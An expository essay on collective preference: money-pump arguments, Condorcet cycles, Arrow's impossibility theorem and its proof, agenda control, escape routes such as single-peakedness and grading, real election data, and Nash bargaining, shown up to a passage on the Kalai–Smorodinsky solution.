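# Can a group of agents with different goals have a coherent direction?

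## What would it mean for a group to have one direction?

People say that a couple wants to go somewhere warm, a firm is trying to break into a new market or a parliament wants lower taxes, just as they would of one person. Sometimes this only means that every member wants the same thing. A theory is needed when the members want different things and act together anyway, by voting, bargaining, taking turns or deferring to whoever chairs the meeting. A *group rule* is any fixed procedure that turns members' preferences into a group choice or ranking. Social choice theory (the study of voting and similar rules), bargaining theory and the philosophy of group agency all examine what such rules produce and whether the results are consistent enough to count as pursuing one goal.

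Decision theorists developed the vocabulary of agents and preferences mainly for individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an "agent" as an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act. Applying this vocabulary to a couple or a parliament assumes that the group itself has preferences, but it may not have any even if each member does.

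### Rankings of outcomes

Suppose a couple is choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes, such as Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. The ordering is *complete* if it compares every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. If the couple has no view on how Cardiff compares with staying at home, their ordering is incomplete. An ordering is *transitive* if ranking X above Y and Y above Z implies ranking X above Z. For example, a couple with a transitive ordering who prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.

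A tie and a missing comparison look alike from outside, since in both cases the couple could go either way. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes them with a small change in price. A penny off the apple settles the choice for someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange, but not for someone who cannot compare them. Groups can easily lack a comparison, as when one partner prefers Cardiff, the other prefers Bangkok, and they have no agreed way of settling it.

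A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. If one partner prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and the other does not mind, moving the booking from Amsterdam to Bangkok is a Pareto improvement. Hardly anyone objects to such changes. But a group ranking built only from them cannot rank two options when members disagree about which is better, and members disagree in most of the cases where a group needs a ranking.

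Economists often look for a group's preferences in its choices. On the *revealed preference* approach, which Da Silva and Bonini (2026) describe for consumers in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, x is revealed preferred to y if someone chose x when y was available. A parliament that funds a road when it could have funded a railway has revealed a preference for the road. The approach suits groups, since a parliament records its votes but has no obvious mind to examine. It also makes completeness nearly automatic because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if preferences are just choices and the agent must choose something, then every pair of options gets compared. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, which makes it unclear who is doing the judging when the agent is a group.

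### Numbers and gambles

A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, such as 0 to Amsterdam, 1 to Bangkok and 2 to Cardiff. When there are finitely many outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 1 and 100 would represent the same ranking.

This becomes a problem when outcomes depend on chance. A coin flip between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first flip has the higher average. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second flip's average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

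We can solve this by asking about gambles directly. A *lottery* yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, for example a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose the couple are indifferent between that lottery and Bangkok for certain. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 for the average to rank gambles correctly. We can still choose the zero and unit freely (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4), but the relative distances are now fixed.

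In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences over lotteries allow this treatment. Their theorem has four axioms:

1. Completeness: the agent compares every pair of lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
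4. The *independence axiom*: mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A couple who prefer Cardiff to Bangkok must also prefer a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

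EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where the lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. It concerns the pattern of preferences, so in principle a committee could satisfy it without any member ever having heard of utility.

It also gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two partners might share the ranking, and even the 3/4, while one loves the idea of Cardiff and the other only thinks it the least bad option. This limit hardly matters for a single chooser, but it matters a great deal when building a group's utility function from those of its members.

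Individuals do not reliably satisfy the axioms either, so violating the independence axiom does not by itself make a group stranger than its members. In a well-known case due to the economist Maurice Allais, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. The two decisions differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, which is $2,400 in the first decision and nothing in the second, whichever option a person chooses. Under the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect which option a person prefers, but for many people they do.

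Two different conditions are also called "independence". *Arrow's independence condition*, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, requires a group rule to rank any two options based only on how members rank those two. *Nash's independence condition*, after the mathematician John Nash, requires the choice to stay the same when options that were not chosen are removed from the menu. Neither involves probability, and a group can meet one of the three conditions while failing another.

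### The money pump

The usual argument for transitive preferences is that an agent without them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson's example is set in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him for each swap, from A to C to B and back to A, so he ends up with his original contract and less money.

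| Trade | Recruit hands over | Recruit receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract A and $20 | Contract C | $20 |
| 2 | Contract C and $20 | Contract B | $40 |
| 3 | Contract B and $20 | Contract A | $60 |

He is back where he began but $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again. A series of trades like this, each acceptable when offered, is called a *money pump*. A board whose majority votes form a cycle could approve the same three trades, one motion at a time.

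A recruit who knows what is coming can avoid the simple money pump by reasoning backwards from the last trade. If he ever holds B, he will pay to get A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave him with A and less money, and he prefers C to that. So he takes the first trade, stops, and keeps C.

Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The recruit again starts with A. The dean first offers to let him keep A for a small fee, with no further offers. If he refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dean offers C in exchange for A. He would take C at the last offer. Foreseeing this, he would take B at the second offer, because he prefers B to C. At the start, he is therefore choosing between B and keeping A for a fee. If the fee is small enough, he prefers to pay it, so his foresight leads him to pay for A when he could have kept it for free by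 refusing all three offers.

This conclusion assumes that the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, that its preferences stay fixed throughout, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Given these assumptions, Gustafsson holds that cyclic preferences are irrational even if nobody ever meets such a dean, because rationality should not depend on which situations happen to come up. For groups, the assumption of fixed preferences is the most fragile, since an election halfway through the series could change them.

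The argument is also weaker for some axioms than for others. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of an agent that violates continuity and might pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. That looks odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson thinks a money pump can establish completeness, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the general claim that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or wastes resources. If Thornley is right, a group with gaps in its ranking may avoid every money pump without having a utility function.

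Proving that a pattern of preference is irrational does not show that the pattern will disappear. Bales points to company boards, which face heavy competitive pressure, yet many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. In a democracy, a new government may undo what the old one paid for. Presumably the losses from these procedures are small in practice or outweighed by the benefits. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what must be true for the threat of loss to make an agent correct its own preferences: the agent can detect the flaw, the likely loss is big enough to bother about, the loss motivates the agent, and the agent can change its preferences. A parliament might fail to meet any of these conditions. For example, changing its preferences would mean changing its voting rule or its members, and both have defenders.

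### Fitting an ordering, pursuing it, holding it

"The firm has a direction" can mean that the firm's choices fit one preference ordering, so that the firm always took the best available outcome on some single ranking. It can also mean that the firm keeps pursuing the outcomes that ordering favors as circumstances change. Or it can mean that the firm has a mechanism that keeps the goal in place and corrects decisions that stray from it.

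Suppose a firm has sold ice cream on one beach for ten years. Its choices are consistent with ranking that beach above every other location. If the council closes the beach and the firm finds out where the swimmers have gone and moves there, it was pursuing sales to swimmers. If it keeps parking by the empty sand, it was doing something else. Suppose the founder of the firm that moved then retires. If the accounts, bonus scheme and hiring policy lead her successor back to the swimmers, the firm has a mechanism that maintains the goal. If they don't, the goal may always have been the founder's rather than the firm's.

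A charity may have a clear charter and a board that enforces it, yet be so badly run that its choices fit no recognisable preference ordering. Conversely, Bales stresses that a system can behave *as if* it maximised expected utility while nothing inside it represents a utility function. This "as if" reading is enough for predicting behaviour, but not for knowing whether the behaviour would continue after a change of personnel.

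Fitting an ordering is the easiest of these properties to satisfy, because any behaviour fits some ordering. Imagine an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These choices violate transitivity if the same fruit at different times counts as the same outcome. But Bales shows that they fit an ordering if the agent values a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. No outcome appears twice, so the preferences don't form a cycle. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function might assign 1 to whatever it in fact does. A parliament that approves a bridge, cancels it and approves it again also maximises a utility function, one that ranks that sequence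 of votes above all others.

Any group's choices can be made to fit a ranking if the outcomes can be redescribed afterwards. If the descriptions are fixed beforehand, very few patterns of choice fit one. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a group that could go either way on each pair has 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of choice, about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of those patterns (10 × 9 × … × 1), or roughly one in ten million, come from a ranking without ties. If a group faced all 45 choices under fixed descriptions and its choices fitted a ranking, the fit would be hard to attribute to chance.

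It is hard to say which descriptions of outcomes should be allowed. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as the same when it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. This rules out most attempts to distinguish outcomes by their date, but people can still disagree about what a group may reasonably care about. Bales argues that saying an agent maximises expected utility is informative only if we have independent grounds for expecting some utility functions and not others. He adds that we must also constrain the agent's probabilities, since odd enough beliefs can justify any action too.

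Whether a group has one direction depends on whether a single ordering of its options predicts its choices, and the formal tests of collective agency build on the same idea. Suppose a parliament has chosen schools over roads, and on another occasion roads over a new airport. Anyone who says it is following one ordering should be willing to predict that it will choose schools over the airport. If it votes for the airport, the claim was wrong, and relabelling the option "an airport in an election year" afterwards does not make the claim right.

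## Does voting give a group a consistent ranking?

With two options, a majority vote always produces a ranking, though the ranking is sometimes a tie. With three options, a majority vote may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three friends are choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and each has complete and transitive preferences.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
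| Ed | Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| Fay | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok |

Dina and Fay prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok. Dina and Ed prefer Bangkok to Cardiff. If the group's ranking were transitive, a majority would prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff, but Ed and Fay prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. Whichever city the friends book, two of them would rather go to one of the others. A travel agent who charged for each change could sell them the same three swaps that the dean sold his recruit, from Amsterdam to Cardiff to Bangkok and back to Amsterdam, with a majority in favour of each swap.

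This pattern is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the majority has no best option, even though each person in the example does. The inconsistency comes from the voting rule, since nobody is irrational.

The friends still have to go somewhere. Suppose they vote on two cities first and then put the winner against the third.

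| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam or Bangkok | Amsterdam | Amsterdam or Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Bangkok or Cardiff | Bangkok | Bangkok or Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff or Bangkok | Bangkok |

The city held back for the second vote always wins. If the friends voted on the cities in a different order each year, an outsider might conclude that their tastes kept changing, even though each friend's ranking stayed the same.

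The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that there is no reason to expect a group to be consistent in the way a person is. Kenneth Arrow replied that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to it. Charles Plott later made this precise by considering a group that divides the options into batches, chooses from each batch, and then chooses among the winners. The group's procedure is *path independent* if the final choice is the same however the options are divided. The friends' procedure fails this test, which matters even to someone who doesn't think of groups as agents, because it means the choice depends on something other than what the members want.

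### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporaries studied voting rules one at a time. Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead wrote down properties that a good rule might have and asked which rules have them all. He assumed a finite number of members and a fixed list of options. Each member has a complete and transitive ordering, with ties allowed, and a group rule turns these orderings into a group ranking. He imposed five conditions:

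1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' orderings. There are 13 ways to order three options if ties are allowed, so a rule for three members must handle 13³ = 2,197 combinations. This excludes rules that work only when members' preferences are similar.
2. *Social ordering.* The result is always complete and transitive. Together with the first condition, this excludes majority voting on pairs, because of cases like the three friends.
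3. *Unanimity*, also known as weak Pareto. If every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group. This excludes a ranking that tradition or a founding document fixes whatever the members want.
4. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer. This excludes adopting the chair's ranking every time.
5. *Arrow's independence condition.* The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank x and y. This excludes most systems that award points for position.

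Arrow's theorem is that, for a group of two or more members with at least three options, no group rule satisfies all five conditions.

The independence condition is the least obvious of these. The Borda count, for example, gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last when there are four options. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, then A scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and B scores 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so the group ranks B above A. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B's score falls to 9 and the group ranks A above B. The group has reversed its ranking of A and B even though all three voters still compare them the same way.

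The example also shows why some theorists want the independence condition. The first voter prefers A, so she gains by pretending to dislike B. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that rules without independence are grossly open to this sort of manipulation, but Gerry Mackie argues that the condition discards relevant information. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

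Arrow's own defence of the condition was weaker. He imagined a candidate dying after people had voted, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people had ranked the dead candidate. But in that example the preferences stay the same and the set of candidates shrinks, which is closer to Nash's independence condition than to Arrow's. Some commentators think Arrow confused two conditions here, though others defend him.

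### Why no rule escapes

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a four-step proof that any rule satisfying unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and independence has a dictator. The proof needs no mathematics beyond keeping track of who prefers what.

1. Suppose every member ranks Bangkok either first or last. Then the group must rank it first or last too. If it didn't, the group would put some city, say Amsterdam, at least level with Bangkok, and Bangkok at least level with another, say Cardiff. Now let every member move Cardiff above Amsterdam while leaving Bangkok where it is. Nobody's comparison of Bangkok with either city has changed, so by independence the group still puts Amsterdam at least level with Bangkok and Bangkok at least level with Cardiff. By transitivity it puts Amsterdam at least level with Cardiff. But everyone now prefers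 Cardiff to Amsterdam, so by unanimity the group does too, which is a contradiction.
2. Start with every member ranking Bangkok last. By unanimity the group ranks it last. Now let the members move Bangkok from last to first, one member at a time. By the end the group must rank it first. By step 1 Bangkok can never be in the middle, so it jumps from last to first when one particular member moves it. Call her the pivot.
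3. Suppose the pivot ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok and Bangkok above Cardiff. Those who moved before her still have Bangkok first, those after her still have it last, and all of them may rank Amsterdam and Cardiff as they like. Everyone compares Amsterdam with Bangkok as they did just before the pivot moved, when the group had Bangkok last, so the group prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok. Everyone compares Bangkok with Cardiff as they did just after she moved, when the group had Bangkok first, so the group prefers Bangkok to Cardiff. By transitivity the group prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, whatever the others think. By independence it does so whenever the pivot does. The same reasoning works for any pair that leaves out Bangkok.
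4. Now repeat the argument with Cardiff in Bangkok's role. Some member dictates every pair that leaves out Cardiff, including Amsterdam and Bangkok. But in step 2 the pivot reversed the group's ranking of Amsterdam and Bangkok by changing only her own. This would be impossible if somebody else dictated that pair, so the pivot is that dictator. The same argument covers every other pair that includes Bangkok.

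With three members who never express ties, every candidate rule can be checked by hand. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows that Arrow's other conditions leave only eight. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, and one follows the minority unless everyone agrees. The last three always reverse one particular member's preference unless everyone agrees, and they cycle too. Suppose that member is Dina, who ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam. Ed ranks Bangkok over Cardiff over Amsterdam, and Fay ranks Cardiff over Amsterdam over Bangkok. Reversing Dina's preferences puts Amsterdam above Bangkok and Bangkok above Cardiff, but all three members prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, so the group must rank Cardiff above Amsterdam, which completes the cycle.

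D'Antoni also proves that for every non-dictatorial rule for three or more members, some combination of preferences produces a cycle, and gives a procedure for finding such a combination. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the result to preferences with ties and prove that some combination produces a cycle through all the options. Such a cycle leaves no clear winner, whereas a cycle of three in a longer list might still have one above it.

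The theorem guarantees that each rule fails for some combination of preferences, but it doesn't show that a given parliament will ever have such a combination. A group could vote for decades on questions its rule handles well, and a single ordering might predict its choices throughout. The theorem alone is therefore too weak to support the conclusion, drawn by some political theorists following William Riker, that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea.

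### Requiring less than full transitivity

Arrow's second condition applies to ties as well as strict preferences, so a group that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C must also be indifferent between A and C. A weaker condition requires only that strict preference be transitive. Plott showed that this is enough for path independence, and Amartya Sen found a non-dictatorial rule that meets it along with Arrow's other conditions.

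Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule gives two powers to a set of members, the oligarchs. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, so does the group. If even one oligarch strictly prefers y to x, the group never strictly prefers x to y. When there is only one oligarch, that member is a dictator. Gibbard called these rules *liberum veto* oligarchies, after the right of any single deputy to block business in the old Polish parliament.

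Suppose Ed and Fay are the oligarchs and the friends have their original preferences. Both prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, so the group does too. They disagree about how Bangkok compares with each of these cities, so the group ranks Bangkok level with both. This isn't a full ordering, since Bangkok is level with two cities that are not level with each other. But there is no cycle of strict preferences, and the group can rule out Amsterdam regardless of the order in which it considers the options.

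The drawback depends on who the oligarchs are. If they are Ed and Fay, Dina's opinion has no effect whenever either of them objects. Making everyone an oligarch removes this inequality, but then one objector among a hundred members can turn a near-unanimous preference into a tie. If all three friends are oligarchs, their original preferences leave every pair of cities tied.

These ties also behave like missing comparisons. A penny off the fare to Bangkok would not settle the choice between Bangkok and Cardiff, because Fay would still veto Bangkok. The group's ranking is close to one built only from Pareto improvements among the oligarchs, and it has the same gaps.

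### Control of the agenda

Cycles are hardest to avoid when a group decides several issues at once. Each possible budget, for example, can be a point on a graph, with spending on schools along one axis and spending on roads along the other. From 1976 onwards, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved several versions of a theorem that majority rule over such a space is usually unstable.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) assumes only that each member's utility function is continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. He shows that we should then generally expect virtually all options to belong to one enormous cycle, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any budget to almost any other. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions. Voting settles down, for example, when some option would survive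 a vote against any other. Without such an option, there may be no clear majority choice, as Feld and Grofman note in *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*.

For example, three members might have 100 units of money to divide. Each wants as much as possible, and they put each proposed division to a majority vote against the current one.

| Division | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Who votes for it over the previous one |
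|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Members 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 0 | 55 | 45 | Members 2 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 5 | 0 | 95 | Members 1 and 3 |

Two of the three members gain at every step. If member 3 chooses the proposals and closes the meeting after the last one, she raises her share from 33 units to 95 through fair votes. But members 1 and 2 would both vote to return to the first division, so the four divisions form a cycle.

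The group can even vote for changes that leave every member worse off. Suppose the members are allowed to waste money, and someone proposes replacing (5, 0, 95) with (6, 1, 0). The proposal passes because members 1 and 2 each gain one unit, although it wastes 93 units. All three members are now worse off than at the start. McKelvey's result covers such cases, because suitable agendas can reach almost any point, including points that are worse for every member than some available alternative.

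In these votes, members look only one step ahead. If they instead know all three proposals in advance and reason backwards, member 2 can see that accepting (0, 55, 45) would lead to (5, 0, 95), which leaves her with nothing. She therefore votes with member 1 to keep (50, 50, 0), and the two of them also reject the third proposal. Member 3 then gets nothing instead of 95 units, and the equal split is not restored. The agenda still decides who wins, and whoever writes it can plan for voters who look ahead.

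Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that plausible agendas are less powerful than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. They find that when members vote on policies represented as points in a space, it is much easier to move the outcome towards the centre of members' preferences than away from it. A sequence of votes that leads to an extreme policy may exist, but ordinary agendas will probably end somewhere in the central area. This makes large swings less likely, but it doesn't give the group a consistent ranking. If one person controls the order of votes, that person's preferences may predict the result better than any ranking attributed to the group.

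### Ways out and their costs

In 1948, Duncan Black found the best-known condition under which majority voting avoids cycles. Suppose the friends are choosing a hotel at £50, £100 or £200 a night. Dina wants the cheapest and Fay the most expensive. Ed likes the £100 hotel best and would rather pay £200 than £50. Each of them has a favourite price and, on either side of it, likes prices less the further away they are, so their preferences are *single-peaked*. If an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always produces a complete and transitive ranking.

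The favourite of the median voter, here Ed's £100 hotel, comes top of that ranking. It beats any more expensive hotel because Ed and everyone who wants to spend less vote for it, and it beats any cheaper one because Ed and everyone who wants to spend more vote for it. Each of these groups is more than half of the voters. The method can fail with an even number of voters, but adding a fixed imaginary ballot, which the economist Hervé Moulin called a phantom voter, solves the problem.

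Black's method gives up unrestricted domain, so it works only while members see the choice in the same terms. For three options on a line, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle one last. In the friends' original dispute, each city is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement of the cities on a line makes their preferences single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) also observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Adding a second issue, such as how far to travel, can bring the cycles back even if everyone has a favourite price and a favourite distance. Discussion may help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting a single line, even when they still disagree about where on it they want to be.

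The group could also draw a member's name from a hat and adopt her ranking. The ranking is certain to be consistent, every member has the same chance of being drawn, and nobody gains by misreporting her preferences. But the group's ranking is consistent only because it is one member's ranking. If the friends drew a new name for each pair of cities, the results could again form a cycle. With their original preferences, each majority view would have a 2/3 chance of prevailing, so the three results would form the majority cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, for a total probability of 1/3.

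Drawing lots can also miss a good compromise. Suppose one partner assigns utilities of 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, and the other assigns 1, 3/4 and 0. A random draw would send them to Amsterdam or Cardiff, with an expected utility of 1/2 for each partner. Both would prefer Bangkok, which gives each of them 3/4.

The trouble may be that rankings contain too little information. Fay may love Cardiff and see little difference between the other two cities, but a ranking can't express this. Sen extended Arrow's framework to include numerical utilities and found that they don't help by themselves. The numbers must also be comparable between people, so that we can ask whether Fay's gain is larger than Dina's loss. If they are, many rules become available, including adding up utilities. But someone has to justify the comparisons, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't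 provide a justification.

Grading requires less than this. Suppose each friend grades the cities on a shared scale of excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and the group ranks the cities by their middle grade. The grades below fit the friends' original orderings.

| | Dina | Ed | Fay | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Bangkok | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
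| Cardiff | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |

The group now ranks Bangkok first, Amsterdam second and Cardiff third, with no cycle. For an odd number of members, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover methods based on grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have developed the method into a voting system called majority judgment.

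The result can go against a majority. Dina and Fay both prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, but the group ranks Bangkok higher. The method also relies on people meaning the same thing by the same grade. If Fay graded every city one step higher, Amsterdam would tie with Bangkok, even though her ranking would be unchanged. Michael Morreau has shown that when people may have very different standards for awarding grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

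### How often real votes cycle

To look for cycles in real votes, researchers need ballots that rank several options. They usually check for a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) did this for nearly 2,000 elections and a large set of online polls.

| Type of vote | Number | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
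| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26% |

These figures don't measure cycles exactly. A vote can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, which is more likely when few people vote, and an election with a Condorcet winner may still have a cycle among the other candidates. Even so, fewer than 1% of the elections and about a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner.

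Both American cases were real cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted in Minneapolis, and if eight of those who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed the two, Arab would have beaten every other candidate.

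*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a more varied collection of rankings, including sports results. In 86% of cases one option beat all the others, in another 8% at least one option lost to none, and in about 6% there was neither. For rankings of cities, about 35% had neither, so the low rate in political elections doesn't carry over to every kind of collective ranking.

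Even without a cycle, a group may not choose the majority's favourite, meaning the candidate who would beat each rival head to head. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, that candidate was Nick Begich. The state used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfers those votes. Begich was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola won.

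There is the least evidence about the kind of vote that worried McKelvey, such as a committee dividing a budget. In the elections that Todd and Volić studied, thousands of voters ranked a handful of candidates, whom they may well have placed roughly from left to right. A budget committee has fewer members and more issues, and it usually votes only on the pairs of plans that reach the agenda. If it votes for the first plan over the second and the second over the third, but never votes on the first against the third, its minutes will look consistent even if the majority's preferences form a cycle.

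## Does a bargain depend on options that nobody chooses?

Bargaining theory takes into account how strongly members feel and what happens if they decide nothing, both of which a majority vote ignores. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in several ways, as an employer and a union can, when neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. He asked how much each should expect to gain if both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

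The *feasible set* contains all the outcomes the pair could bring about, each written as a pair of utilities. The *disagreement point* is what each member gets if they reach no agreement. Since the pair can agree to let a lottery decide, any average of two feasible outcomes is feasible too. Nash looked for a rule that picks one outcome from every such situation and meets four conditions:

1. *Efficiency.* The rule never picks an outcome if another feasible one is better for both members.
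2. *Symmetry.* If swapping the two members leaves the situation unchanged, both get the same utility.
3. *Scale invariance.* Changing the zero or the unit of one member's utility function makes no difference to what the pair agree on.
4. *Nash's independence condition.* If we remove options that the rule did not pick, it still picks the same outcome.

Exactly one rule meets all four. If d₁ and d₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point, it picks the feasible outcome with the highest value of

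(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two members' gains. Economists call this quantity the *Nash product* and the outcome the *Nash solution*.

Nash's own example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money.

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
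| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the Nash solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, so their gains are 12 and 5, and the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball as well, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be only 56.

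If we measured Jack's utility in units a tenth of the size, all his numbers would be ten times larger. Every product would also be ten times larger, so the same trade would still have the largest product. If we added the gains instead, the ranking of trades would depend on the units. In the original units the sum is higher if Bill keeps the ball (18 against 17), but in the new units it is higher if he gives it away (62 against 54). Choosing by the product therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's.

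The proof relies heavily on the independence condition. We can choose units so that the outcome with the highest product gives each member a utility of 1. No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no pair of utilities adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, the symmetry and efficiency conditions require the rule to pick (1, 1). The pair never had the extra outcomes in the larger set, and by the independence condition, the rule still picks (1, 1) when they are removed.

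The efficiency condition is less important. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that it can be replaced by the requirement that both members end up better off than without an agreement. Together with the other three conditions, this requirement guarantees that the pair wastes nothing.

### A cap that changes the bargain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave four different conditions for two-person bargaining and proved that they too lead to a unique rule. Under this rule, each member gets the same fraction of their own maximum gain, and that fraction is as large as possible. A member's maximum gain is the most they could gain without leaving the other worse off than disagreement would.

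Suppose Gina and Hal have one unit of money to divide, each person's utility equals their share, and both get nothing if they disagree. The most either could get is the whole unit, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is half each. The Nash solution is also half each, because the product of their shares, x(1 − x), is highest at x = 1/2.

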